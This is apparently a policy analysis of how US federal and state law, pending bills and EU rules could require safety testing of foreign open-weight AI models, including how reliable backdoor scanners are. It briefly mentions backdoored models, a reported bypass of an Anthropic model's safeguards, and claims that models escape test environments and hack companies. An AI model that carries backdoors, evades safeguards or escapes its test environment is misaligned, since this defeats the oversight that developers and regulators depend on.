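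How much a clean scan should reassure a buyer depends mostly on how many real backdoors the scanner catches. If p is the chance of a backdoor before the scan, d the share of backdoors that the scanner finds and f its false-alarm rate, the chance that remains after a clean result is

p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose a buyer estimates a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor, and the scanner's false-alarm rate is 2.2%. If the scan finds nothing, that chance falls to about 0.15% with a scanner that detects 85% of backdoors, but only to about 0.9% with one that detects 10%. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the detection rate for the largest Chinese models. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash has about 40 times as many parameters as the largest model in Microsoft's tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 200 times as many.

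## What US law already requires and permits

No US law in force requires a foreign developer to let anyone test a model before publishing its weights. The main federal programme for early testing is voluntary and leaves out open-weight models. Older laws give agencies some power over foreign technology, exports, government purchases and unfair business practices, but Congress wrote most of them for other products. Agencies can enforce these laws much more easily against American hosts and users than against a developer in Beijing.

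### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up two things.

One was a classified set of benchmarks for hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The other was a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model they are still building qualifies, and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Developers can also help choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

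Agencies can't use this part of the order as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Congress could still pass a testing law, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws.

The order's text does not exclude open-weight or foreign models. The exclusion comes from the framework officials wrote afterwards, which the White House showed to selected companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as closed-source and states that it does not restrict open models after their release. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published the framework. A foreign developer that wanted to take part would therefore have trouble finding out what the programme involves.

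Fortune (2026) noted that the exclusion seems to apply to the models that worry Washington most, those of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Officials could change this without a new law. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that they had told companies they were considering adding open-weight models later. But Moonshot would still have to volunteer. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". American companies take part largely to stay on good terms with the government, which matters much less to a Chinese company.

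Even a willing developer would get only part of the testing that open-weight models need. The order's benchmarks cover hacking, so they would not show whether a model helps with biological weapons or contains a backdoor. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warned that the review might be too short to identify some risks.

### The White House accord

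On 29 September 2026, leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration calls AI "Super Intelligence"). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

The accord calls for each company to have internal controls that track dangerous capabilities, a dedicated team to run those controls, an outside auditor to check them, and an independent board committee to oversee the work (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", and it refers only vaguely to future laws (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

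The companies agreed to form the safety team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

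The accord does little about foreign open-weight models, even those on American servers. Each signatory accepted responsibility for "developing its own technology safely", which doesn't obviously cover a model it hosts for someone else. Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of the largest catalogues of foreign models, did not sign.

### Commerce's power over foreign technology

The Commerce Department probably has the strongest existing power over foreign weights. That power rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. In 2019 Trump used the act to issue Executive Order 13873, on foreign information technology. Commerce's regulations under that order let it prohibit a transaction, or allow it with conditions, if the technology comes from a company under the control or jurisdiction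 of a "foreign adversary". The technology's use must also pose an unacceptable risk to national security or an undue risk to important systems.

China is on the list of foreign adversaries. France is not, so this power does not reach Mistral.

The regulations cover "use" and "installation" as well as imports, so Commerce could direct an order at an American host or buyer. It can also require people involved in a transaction to hand over information under oath, which might include test results they already have. In 2024 Commerce used these regulations to ban US sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. In January 2025 it issued a rule against certain Chinese and Russian software and hardware in cars. That rule also requires manufacturers and importers to file declarations that they comply. Commerce has not issued a rule for AI, though one could, in principle, require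 US hosts to test a Chinese model before offering it.

Any such rule would be open to challenge under the 1977 act itself, which bars presidents from using its powers to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials". This exception covers every format and means of transmission, and is not limited to the examples the statute lists, such as publications, films and compact disks.

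Two federal judges applied the exception to software in 2020, when Commerce tried to ban TikTok under the same emergency powers. They blocked the restrictions, partly because the app carried users' videos and other expressive material. The government dropped its appeals after President Biden withdrew the order, so no appeals court settled the question. Congress later forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell or shut down the app through a law that did not rely on the 1977 act.

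Whether model weights count as informational materials is an open question. A developer could argue that a weights file is literally information, a list of numbers that anyone may copy. Commerce could reply that a model is a working product, closer to Kaspersky's antivirus software than to a film. The TikTok rulings are of limited help to the developer because the judges were protecting what users posted, and a weights file contains no posts. The government would have a stronger case if it regulated paid hosting services but not downloads, though a court could still treat that as indirect regulation of the file.

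Blocking transactions individually is also slow compared with how quickly customers adopt new models, because the parties get 30 days to respond when Commerce proposes to block one. A general rule written in advance would avoid that delay, but Commerce would have to decide how the rule applied to derivative models such as Chimera, whose developer is German.

### What the Entity List does to Zhipu

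The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025. Anyone who wants to send the company goods, software or technology covered by US export rules now needs a licence, which the department usually refuses. The list doesn't forbid Americans to receive things from Zhipu, and downloading GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face sends the company nothing that requires a licence.

A listing restricts a company's access to American technology but doesn't stop Americans from using its models. Axios described a listing as "effectively cutting off U.S. access without a license", which fits only the restriction on technology. Hugging Face and CAISI both used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in July 2026, a year and a half after Zhipu was listed. An American company working closely with Zhipu would have to be more careful, because sending it unpublished code or technical help could count as an export.

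In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" over distillation, as Uren reported. Treasury sanctions are the harsher of the two, since they generally forbid Americans to do any business with the sanctioned company. If Moonshot were sanctioned, a US host paying it for a commercial licence would have to stop. But the same exception for informational materials applies to sanctions issued under the 1977 act, so a free download might remain legal. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not listed any company over distillation by mid-October.

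A listing can make it harder for a company to buy chips for its next model, but it does not give the government a way to test the current one.

### Export rules and the letter to Anthropic

US export rules govern what leaves the country, so they do not cover Chinese weights arriving on an American server. The rules also exempt "published" software and technology, meaning anything the public can get and freely pass on. Most open weights fit that description once they are online. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but expressly excluded published ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

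The Commerce Department has much more power over an American company whose weights are still private. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order disclaiming mandatory licensing, the department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for exports that the general rules might not cover. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes the letter's terms and what followed.

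| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce required a licence before Anthropic gave foreigners access to its Mythos and Fable models, including foreign employees in the United States |
| Soon afterwards | Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones |
| 26 June | Commerce exempted access to Mythos 5 for about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies |
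| 30 June | Commerce lifted the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 |

The letter was a response to a reported way around the models' safeguards that could have exposed their full hacking ability. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026) reports that in late June the government also got OpenAI to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners, with officials approving access case by case. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gao that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a security risk in a model. Five Democratic senators questioned the basis for the restrictions on Anthropic.

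Commerce could make testing a condition of a licence, so this power can in effect require testing. It worked on Anthropic because the company held the only copies that mattered and had staff, customers and servers within reach of American law. A similar letter to Moonshot about Kimi K3.1 Pro would not have worked, because Moonshot made the weights in China and anyone could download them after early November.

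The government could block public access to a closed American model for over two weeks because someone had found a way around its safeguards, but it had no comparable way to stop an open Chinese model with similar hacking capabilities.

### Bans on government devices

Governments have more freedom to decide what they use themselves. In early 2025 the Navy and the Commerce Department told staff not to use DeepSeek. Texas banned it from state devices that January, and New York and Virginia followed in February. Texas has since added other Chinese AI developers to its list of prohibited technologies.

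New York's and Virginia's orders applied to DeepSeek's application, and officials justified them mainly by the risk of data reaching China. Such orders may not cover a product that runs DeepSeek's weights on an American cloud. State technology offices can interpret their orders more broadly, but a purchasing officer may not know that a product uses the weights.

Congress went further for the military in section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. The section directs the Pentagon to remove from its systems and devices any AI developed by DeepSeek or by High-Flyer, the Chinese investment fund behind DeepSeek. Contractors may not use such AI on defence contracts either. Because the provision depends on who developed the AI, it covers privately hosted copies of the weights as well as the app. The law allows waivers for purposes such as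 research and evaluation, so the military can still study these models.

These bans apply only to government work. A defence contractor can still use Qwen in its other business, though it may decide that keeping two sets of tools is too much trouble. Proposals in Congress would cover more developers and agencies. None of the bans in force depends on how a model performs in a test, so DeepSeek could not get back onto Pentagon devices by publishing a safer model.

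### Consumer protection law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. If a US host falsely advertised that it had tested a Chinese model for security, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against the host for deception. Unfairness is harder to prove because the practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

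Since 2006 the FTC Act has expressly covered foreign conduct that is likely to cause reasonably foreseeable injury in the United States. The FTC could therefore open a case against DeepSeek, though collecting a penalty from a company with few American assets would be difficult. State attorneys general can enforce similar state laws. In February 2025 Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, opened an investigation into DeepSeek's privacy practices and demanded documents from Apple and Google, whose app stores carried the DeepSeek app. Going through American intermediaries is often the practical way to investigate a company abroad.

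Consumer law can lead to compulsory testing, but only after the FTC has evidence of a violation. Its settlements over poor data security often require a company to have outside experts assess its security every two years. Publishing a capable model without testing it is not clearly a violation.

The Rytr case shows that the current FTC is reluctant to treat possible misuse as a violation. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, an American company that sold an AI writing tool, of giving customers the means to produce fake reviews, and Rytr accepted an order to stop offering the feature. In December 2025 the commission, under new leadership, set the order aside, partly because the complaint relied on what customers might do with the tool. The publisher of an open-weight model could make the same defence if a criminal used the weights to attack a bank.

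### The state frontier laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. "Large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million including affiliated companies, must also publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

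Nothing in these definitions depends on nationality, and the act's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. Posting weights on Hugging Face therefore counts. The thresholds are a bigger obstacle. A common estimate of the computing used for a model's main training run is

operations ≈ 6 × weights active for each token × number of training tokens

DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion active weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold of 10²⁶. Kimi K3.1 Pro is much larger, with 2.8 trillion weights in total. If about 5% of them are active at a time, roughly the proportion Zhou gave for Reflection's Beam, Moonshot would have needed about 120 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, eight times what DeepSeek used for V3. California also counts later training, including reinforcement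 learning, so K3.1 Pro could be closer to the threshold than this suggests, but it is probably still below it.

The revenue test also excludes some companies. Zhipu and MiniMax had revenue far below $500 million in 2025. Alibaba and Xiaomi pass easily because of their other businesses. Alibaba is therefore the company most likely to meet both tests, and it has kept its largest recent model closed.

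Computing power is an awkward measure for these models. Distillation and better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing, so a model can match the hacking ability of last year's best models and stay under the threshold. American companies that adapt a Chinese model mostly stay under it too, because it counts only the computing a developer uses itself.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law, with the same computing and revenue thresholds. It covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it could apply to a foreign developer with customers there. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence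 Safety Measures Act in July 2026. Mills reported that it requires frontier developers to disclose and manage catastrophic risks, with disclosures starting in January 2027, and that it provides for outside audits.

A foreign developer above the thresholds could still ignore these laws with little consequence if it had no office, staff or bank account in the United States. It could refuse to appear in court, and a Chinese court would be very unlikely to enforce an American fine. California's attorney general could sue Alibaba, which has American business to protect. None of the laws makes a US host responsible if a foreign developer fails to publish its framework.

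The future of state AI laws is uncertain because a December 2025 executive order set up a federal task force to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot override a state statute by itself, according to JD Supra, so California's law remains in force unless Congress or a court acts.

California's law requires a large developer to explain how it assesses catastrophic risks and how far outsiders took part, and to follow its own framework. It does not prescribe any particular test, so the testing a developer must do depends on what it has promised. For example, a company that promised to have an independent laboratory try to modify its weights before release would have to do so.

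### Which existing powers could compel a test

| Power | Whom it binds | Can it compel a test of a foreign open-weight model? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 and its framework | Nobody; developers of closed models may volunteer | No |
| White House accord | Six American companies, by promise only | No |
| Commerce's power over foreign technology | People and companies under US jurisdiction, including hosts | Perhaps, as a condition on hosting or use; the exception for informational materials could prevent it |
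| Entity List | Anyone exporting controlled items to a listed company | No |
| Treasury sanctions | Americans dealing with a sanctioned company | No |
| Export licences and is-informed letters | Exporters of unpublished technology under US control | No; for a closed American model, testing could be a licence condition |
| Bans on government devices and in defence contracts | Agencies, their staff and some contractors | No; they prohibit use whatever a test finds |
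| Consumer protection law | Companies that deceive or unfairly injure US consumers | Only through an order or settlement after a violation |
| California's frontier law, and New York's from January 2027 | Developers above the computing threshold, with most duties for those above the revenue threshold | Only tests that the developer has promised in its own framework |
| Illinois's frontier law, in stages from January 2027 | Frontier developers as the act defines them | Possibly through its audit provisions, if the developer falls within the act and Illinois can enforce them |

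## Bills that would require testing before release

Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would replace the voluntary federal scheme with binding duties, but none has become law. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bills differ most in how they determine which models are covered. One bases coverage on what a model can do, while others base it on how much computing power its developer used. This choice largely determines whether the rules cover Chinese open-weight models. Three of the bills have detailed published texts.

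| | Warner's bill | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | "Providers" of frontier models | Anyone who develops, owns or substantially modifies a covered model | Developers, with more duties for the biggest |
| Trigger | Dangerous capability | More than 10²⁶ training operations | More than 10²⁶ training operations |
| Who tests | National Security Agency (NSA) | Energy Department | The developer; licensed outsiders review the biggest |
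| Deadline | Weights to the NSA 21 days before release | Join the testing programme before release | Publish a report by the time of release |
| Penalty | At least $100,000 a day | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day per violation |
| Open weights | No exemption | "Deploy" includes open-source release | "Deploy" includes offering a model for copying |
| Foreign developers | No separate clause | No separate clause | No separate clause |
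| US hosts | Unclear | Only if they own or substantially modify the model | Only under an emergency order |

### Warner's bill: weights to the NSA

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote the bill that best fits open-weight models. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. A Chinese model that needed little computing power would still be covered if it was good enough at hacking. The words "could be modified" also cover what a model might become after release, which the other two definitions don't. But the bill sets no limit on how much someone could spend on modifications, so it could cover almost any large model.

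A new board inside NIST would determine which capabilities count. Its members would come from five parts of the government and from outside, including experts who work for AI companies. The board would have 120 days after enactment to hold its first meeting, but the bill sets no later start date for the duty to submit models. For the first few months, a company might have to guess whether its model was covered.

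The provider of a covered model would have to give the NSA's AI Security Center the weights and the software needed to run them at least 21 days before introducing the model into "interstate or foreign commerce". In three weeks the NSA could remove the model's refusals and run automated tests, but probably not finish a full search for the most dangerous version. Companies that run power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure could also test the model against their own systems in a secure test-bed.

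The NSA would share voluntary security guidance based on the tests. The bill would not let the agency stop a release, so a provider that handed over an alarming model could still publish it on day 22.

The provider would also have to enter the model in a public-release registry at NIST. If NIST found that a provider had skipped the NSA step, it would notify the Attorney General, who would give the provider seven days to fix the violation before starting a case.

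Moonshot would be very unlikely to send unreleased weights to an American spy agency, and Beijing could forbid it from doing so. Mistral might also refuse. Foreign companies would find it easier to accept CAISI as the recipient, though the NSA has more experience with hacking. The published text of Warner's bill still has blanks for the bill number and committee.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department, which runs the national nuclear laboratories. Nobody could deploy a covered system without taking part, and the department could ask for the system's weights, code and training data.

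The programme would have to use attacks at least as strong as those it expects in the real world. It would also arrange blind evaluations and give each developer a formal report. But the bill doesn't set a pass mark or say how long before release a developer must submit its model. A developer that had joined and answered every request could argue that it was free to release the model before testing finished.

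The bill covers some American companies that build on foreign models, because it applies to anyone who "substantially modifies" a system above the threshold. If Kimi K2.5 had been above that threshold, Anysphere would probably have had to enrol Composer 2. The department could then have asked Anysphere for Composer 2's training data, although only Moonshot has the portion used to train Kimi.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. In September 2026 the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). A broader draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn has the same main headings in its table of contents, so parts of the proposal could advance in another bill.

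### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the original FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The July 2026 text of the act has three levels of duty.

| Developer | Size test, over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | A public report on each new model; reports of serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A published plan for managing catastrophic risks; a yearly audit; registration with the Commerce Department |
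| Very large frontier developer | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing review by an independent organisation that the department has licensed |

The July version is mainly a disclosure and audit law. The report must describe any catastrophic risk assessments the developer carried out under its plan, and their results. A developer below the "large" level doesn't need a plan, so its report could list no tests and still comply. The licensed reviewers of the very large companies would report at least every six months, but a company could release several models between reports.

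Some Chinese developers sell access to a model before they publish its weights, and one clause of the bill deals well with this gap. It lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, which requires a new report if it calls for a fresh risk assessment. Under this rule, a developer in Moonshot's position could not rely on the report for its online service when it uploaded the weights twelve days later.

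The bill's strongest provision is an emergency power that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, followed by a renewable final order lasting 90 days. An order would normally also cover fine-tuned, quantised and merged versions of the model. Violators could face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

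An order would also apply to later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, including a Chinese model distilled from an American one. But it would bind only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. A company that secretly copied the model's answers would be hard to describe as acting together with its developer, so the order could cover the distilled model without binding the company that made it.

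The emergency power would also replace other federal powers to restrict a frontier developer's model because of imminent catastrophic risk. For models above the threshold, the government could no longer act on that risk through an export letter like the one it sent Anthropic. Nor could the Commerce Department use its power over foreign technology for that reason, though it could still use it on other grounds, such as spying.

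Trahan has since published a revised version. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revision contains no binding federal safety standards and, unlike the July text, leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined the new bill, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

### Proposals that would let the government block a model

During the summer, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, worked on a stronger proposal with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. According to a Reuters account relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block some unsafe models. Companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The draft would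 also override state AI laws.

The negotiators also discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). They disagreed over who would run the tests. Gold reported on 10 September in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that senators might introduce the bill the following week. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

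A week later, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released an AI safety framework that includes a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control Congress from January, which would make Cantwell a likely choice to lead the committee.

Two further proposals appeared within about two weeks of each other.

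- The SAFE AI Act comes from Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. They published an outline on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any use, including use within the company. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that was too dangerous. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the current bills but point out that most of it would take effect only after 18 months.
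- The MONITOR Act comes from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, who introduced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing.

The SAFE AI Act's method depends on evaluators having access to the developer's offices. They could work in OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, but would need both the company and the Chinese government to agree before working in Moonshot's offices in Beijing.

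Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, took a different approach in July with the AI Kill Switch Act, which deals with models that have already caused trouble. The largest developers would have to report incidents and be able to shut down, slow or suspend their systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the department could use the shutdown power only in certain emergencies. Lieu was still promoting the bill in September.

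A kill switch suits a closed model better than an open-weight one. Moonshot could shut down its own Kimi service, but not copies of the model that other people run. Building a remote switch into open weights would not help much, because a user could run the weights with different software or without an internet connection.

### Why 10²⁶ operations misses most Chinese models

A rough estimate, counting six operations per active weight for each training token, put DeepSeek-V3 at a thirtieth of California's threshold. The same method gives similar results for newer models. The inputs below are the developers' own figures.

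| Model | Active weights | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3% |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 32 billion | About 30.5 trillion, including those used for Kimi K2 | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 49 billion | More than 32 trillion | At least 9.4 × 10²⁴ | At least 9% |

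The estimate leaves out later training such as reinforcement learning, which the FRONTIER Act counts. But to reach the 10²⁶ threshold, DeepSeek would have had to use nearly ten times as much computing on V4 Pro's later training as on its main training run, which is very unlikely. Neither bill that uses this threshold would therefore have covered V4 Pro, which CAISI put about eight months behind the American frontier.

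Kimi K3.1 Pro is closer to 10²⁶ training operations but probably below it. If 5% of its weights are active at a time, its training would have passed 10²⁵ operations after about 12 trillion tokens.

Neither bill makes it easy to lower the threshold. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. The July FRONTIER Act would require officials to consider more efficient training methods when they review the threshold, but would allow them only to raise it.

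The same version would have barred states from imposing new duties on any AI developer for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports, even if the developer was too small for the federal duties. A Chinese developer below 10²⁶ operations would have faced neither the federal duties nor new state duties in these areas.

A computing threshold is useful because a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts, and a single number is hard to dispute in court. A capability threshold like Warner's avoids the problem of efficient models, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires a test. A law could set a lower computing threshold for a short screening test, and require the full evaluation only for models that do well on dangerous tasks.

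### A Beijing upload under each bill

Suppose Congress has passed all three detailed bills and every duty in them is in force. A company in Beijing with no American office then uploads the weights of a new model to Hugging Face. The model is about as good at hacking as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and an American cloud company lists it the next day.

| Bill | If training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations | If training took 2 × 10²⁶ operations |
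|---|---|---|
| Warner's | The Beijing company gave the NSA no access and did not register. The cloud company broke the same duties if it is a "provider". | The same |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Nobody broke a duty. | The Beijing company released the model without joining the programme. The cloud company broke no duty unless it owns the model or substantially modified it. |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Nobody broke a duty. | The Beijing company published no report. If it is "large", it may also lack a risk plan, an audit and a registration. The cloud company broke no duty. |

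Whether the Beijing company's upload counts as commerce would matter under each bill. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill borrows its definition of commerce from federal gun law, which includes commerce between a place in one state and any place outside that state, so it would cover a sale from Beijing to Ohio. The company could argue that giving away a file is not commerce, but that argument would be weaker if it also sold access to the model.

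The Attorney General could sue the Beijing company and probably win by default if nobody appeared in court. A year's fines at Warner's minimum rate would come to $36.5 million. The government would have difficulty collecting the money because the company has nothing in the United States to seize.

The cloud company is much easier to reach, but whether Warner's bill covers it depends mainly on the word "provider", which the bill doesn't define. The bill repeatedly says "developers or providers", which suggests that a provider can be someone other than the developer. If that includes hosts, a cloud company would have to give the NSA the weights and then wait 21 days before listing the model. Microsoft listed DeepSeek's R1 nine days after its release. But a court could decide that hosts aren't covered, because the bill's purpose is to test models before their public release, and the public will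 already have this model by tomorrow.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could issue an emergency order if the model was above the threshold and the danger was imminent. The order would take effect only once officials had served it on the developer, and delivering legal papers in China through official channels often takes months. It would bind the cloud company only if that company knew of the order and was acting with the developer. A host that pays the developer for a commercial licence would probably fit that description, but one that downloaded the model under the MIT licence could say it was acting alone.

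If the MONITOR Act's licensing system applied to foreign developers, it would treat the upload as an unapproved release. The SAFE AI Act and the Senate draft would let officials block a model, but they would not learn of this one until after thousands of people could have downloaded it.

### What "withdraw" could mean

To avoid a case under Warner's bill, the Beijing company would have to show within seven days that it had given the NSA access and had "withdrawn" the model from commerce. The first part is trivial by then, because the NSA can download the model itself. Withdrawing it could mean any of four things:

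1. The company deletes its upload and stops selling access to the model.
2. It also asks hosts to remove their copies.
3. Hosts actually remove them.
4. Everyone who has the weights deletes them.

The company can do only the first two. Under the MIT licence, it could not even demand that a host stop hosting the model. A stricter licence might let it do so, but a criminal would ignore the demand.

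A court would probably accept one of the first two meanings, since the bill calculates fines only for days when a model "controlled by that person" is available. The company no longer controls copies others have downloaded. A strict reading would also make the right to fix a violation impossible to use for open weights.

The easier reading creates a loophole. If NIST took as long to reach a finding as UK AISI took to publish its results on K3.1 Pro, the seven days would end about 41 days after the upload. The company could then delete its own copy, offer the NSA access, and apparently owe nothing, even though the model would still be running on other people's computers. Congress could close the loophole by fining companies for the days before the notice, or by letting them fix a violation only while the model's weights are still private.

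A withdrawal order for a public model would be most effective if it named the American hosts and required each to stop selling access. Khawam similarly argues that export controls can still work after publication only if they apply at the right points in the supply chain.

### The European Union's rules

The EU already has a law of this kind. Its AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, including developers outside the EU that offer their models there. Developers of models already on the EU market before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

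The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American bills' threshold. The European Commission can also designate a less heavily trained model because of its capabilities or reach. On the rough estimate above, V4 Pro is just under the European threshold, though its later training could have pushed it over. Kimi K3.1 Pro is almost certainly above it.

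Most open-source models are exempt from some of the act's paperwork, but the exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk. The developer must then:

- notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the computing threshold or learning that it will;
- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds;
- report serious incidents and protect the model against theft;
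- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

The developer runs or arranges these tests itself and does not need the Commission's approval to release the model. The Commission can later evaluate the model itself, and can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Recalling an open-weight model presents the same difficulty as withdrawing one under Warner's bill.

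The American texts leave open whom regulators can hold responsible when a model's developer is out of reach. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines address this problem. If a developer clearly excludes the EU market from its release and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, that company takes on the developer's duties, though it may struggle to document training it had no part in.

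The Commission could not fine model developers until 2 August 2026, so there is little enforcement to judge so far. No fine against a Chinese developer under these rules appears to be public. Mistral signed the voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply, but no Chinese developer had signed it when the rules took effect.

An earlier Italian case under data protection law shows what may happen. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator questioned DeepSeek about its app, and the company replied that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, although Italians could still download the model weights.

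### Arguments for and against

Supporters say companies should not judge the safety of their own products. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argued that developers write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Hawley and Blumenthal made much the same argument in their letter asking for a vote. The thin safety reports from Chinese and French developers support this argument at least as well as the American incidents do.

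Some supporters also expect safety rules to help business. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, compared the kill switch to the brakes that let cars go fast, arguing that customers will trust controllable systems with more important work. This is plausible for banks and hospitals but less convincing for the many companies that choose Chinese models for their low price.

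Opponents worry that the bills could slow American companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation", and President Trump wrote that Chinese leader Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, as Solender reported. But China requires security assessments before many public AI services launch.

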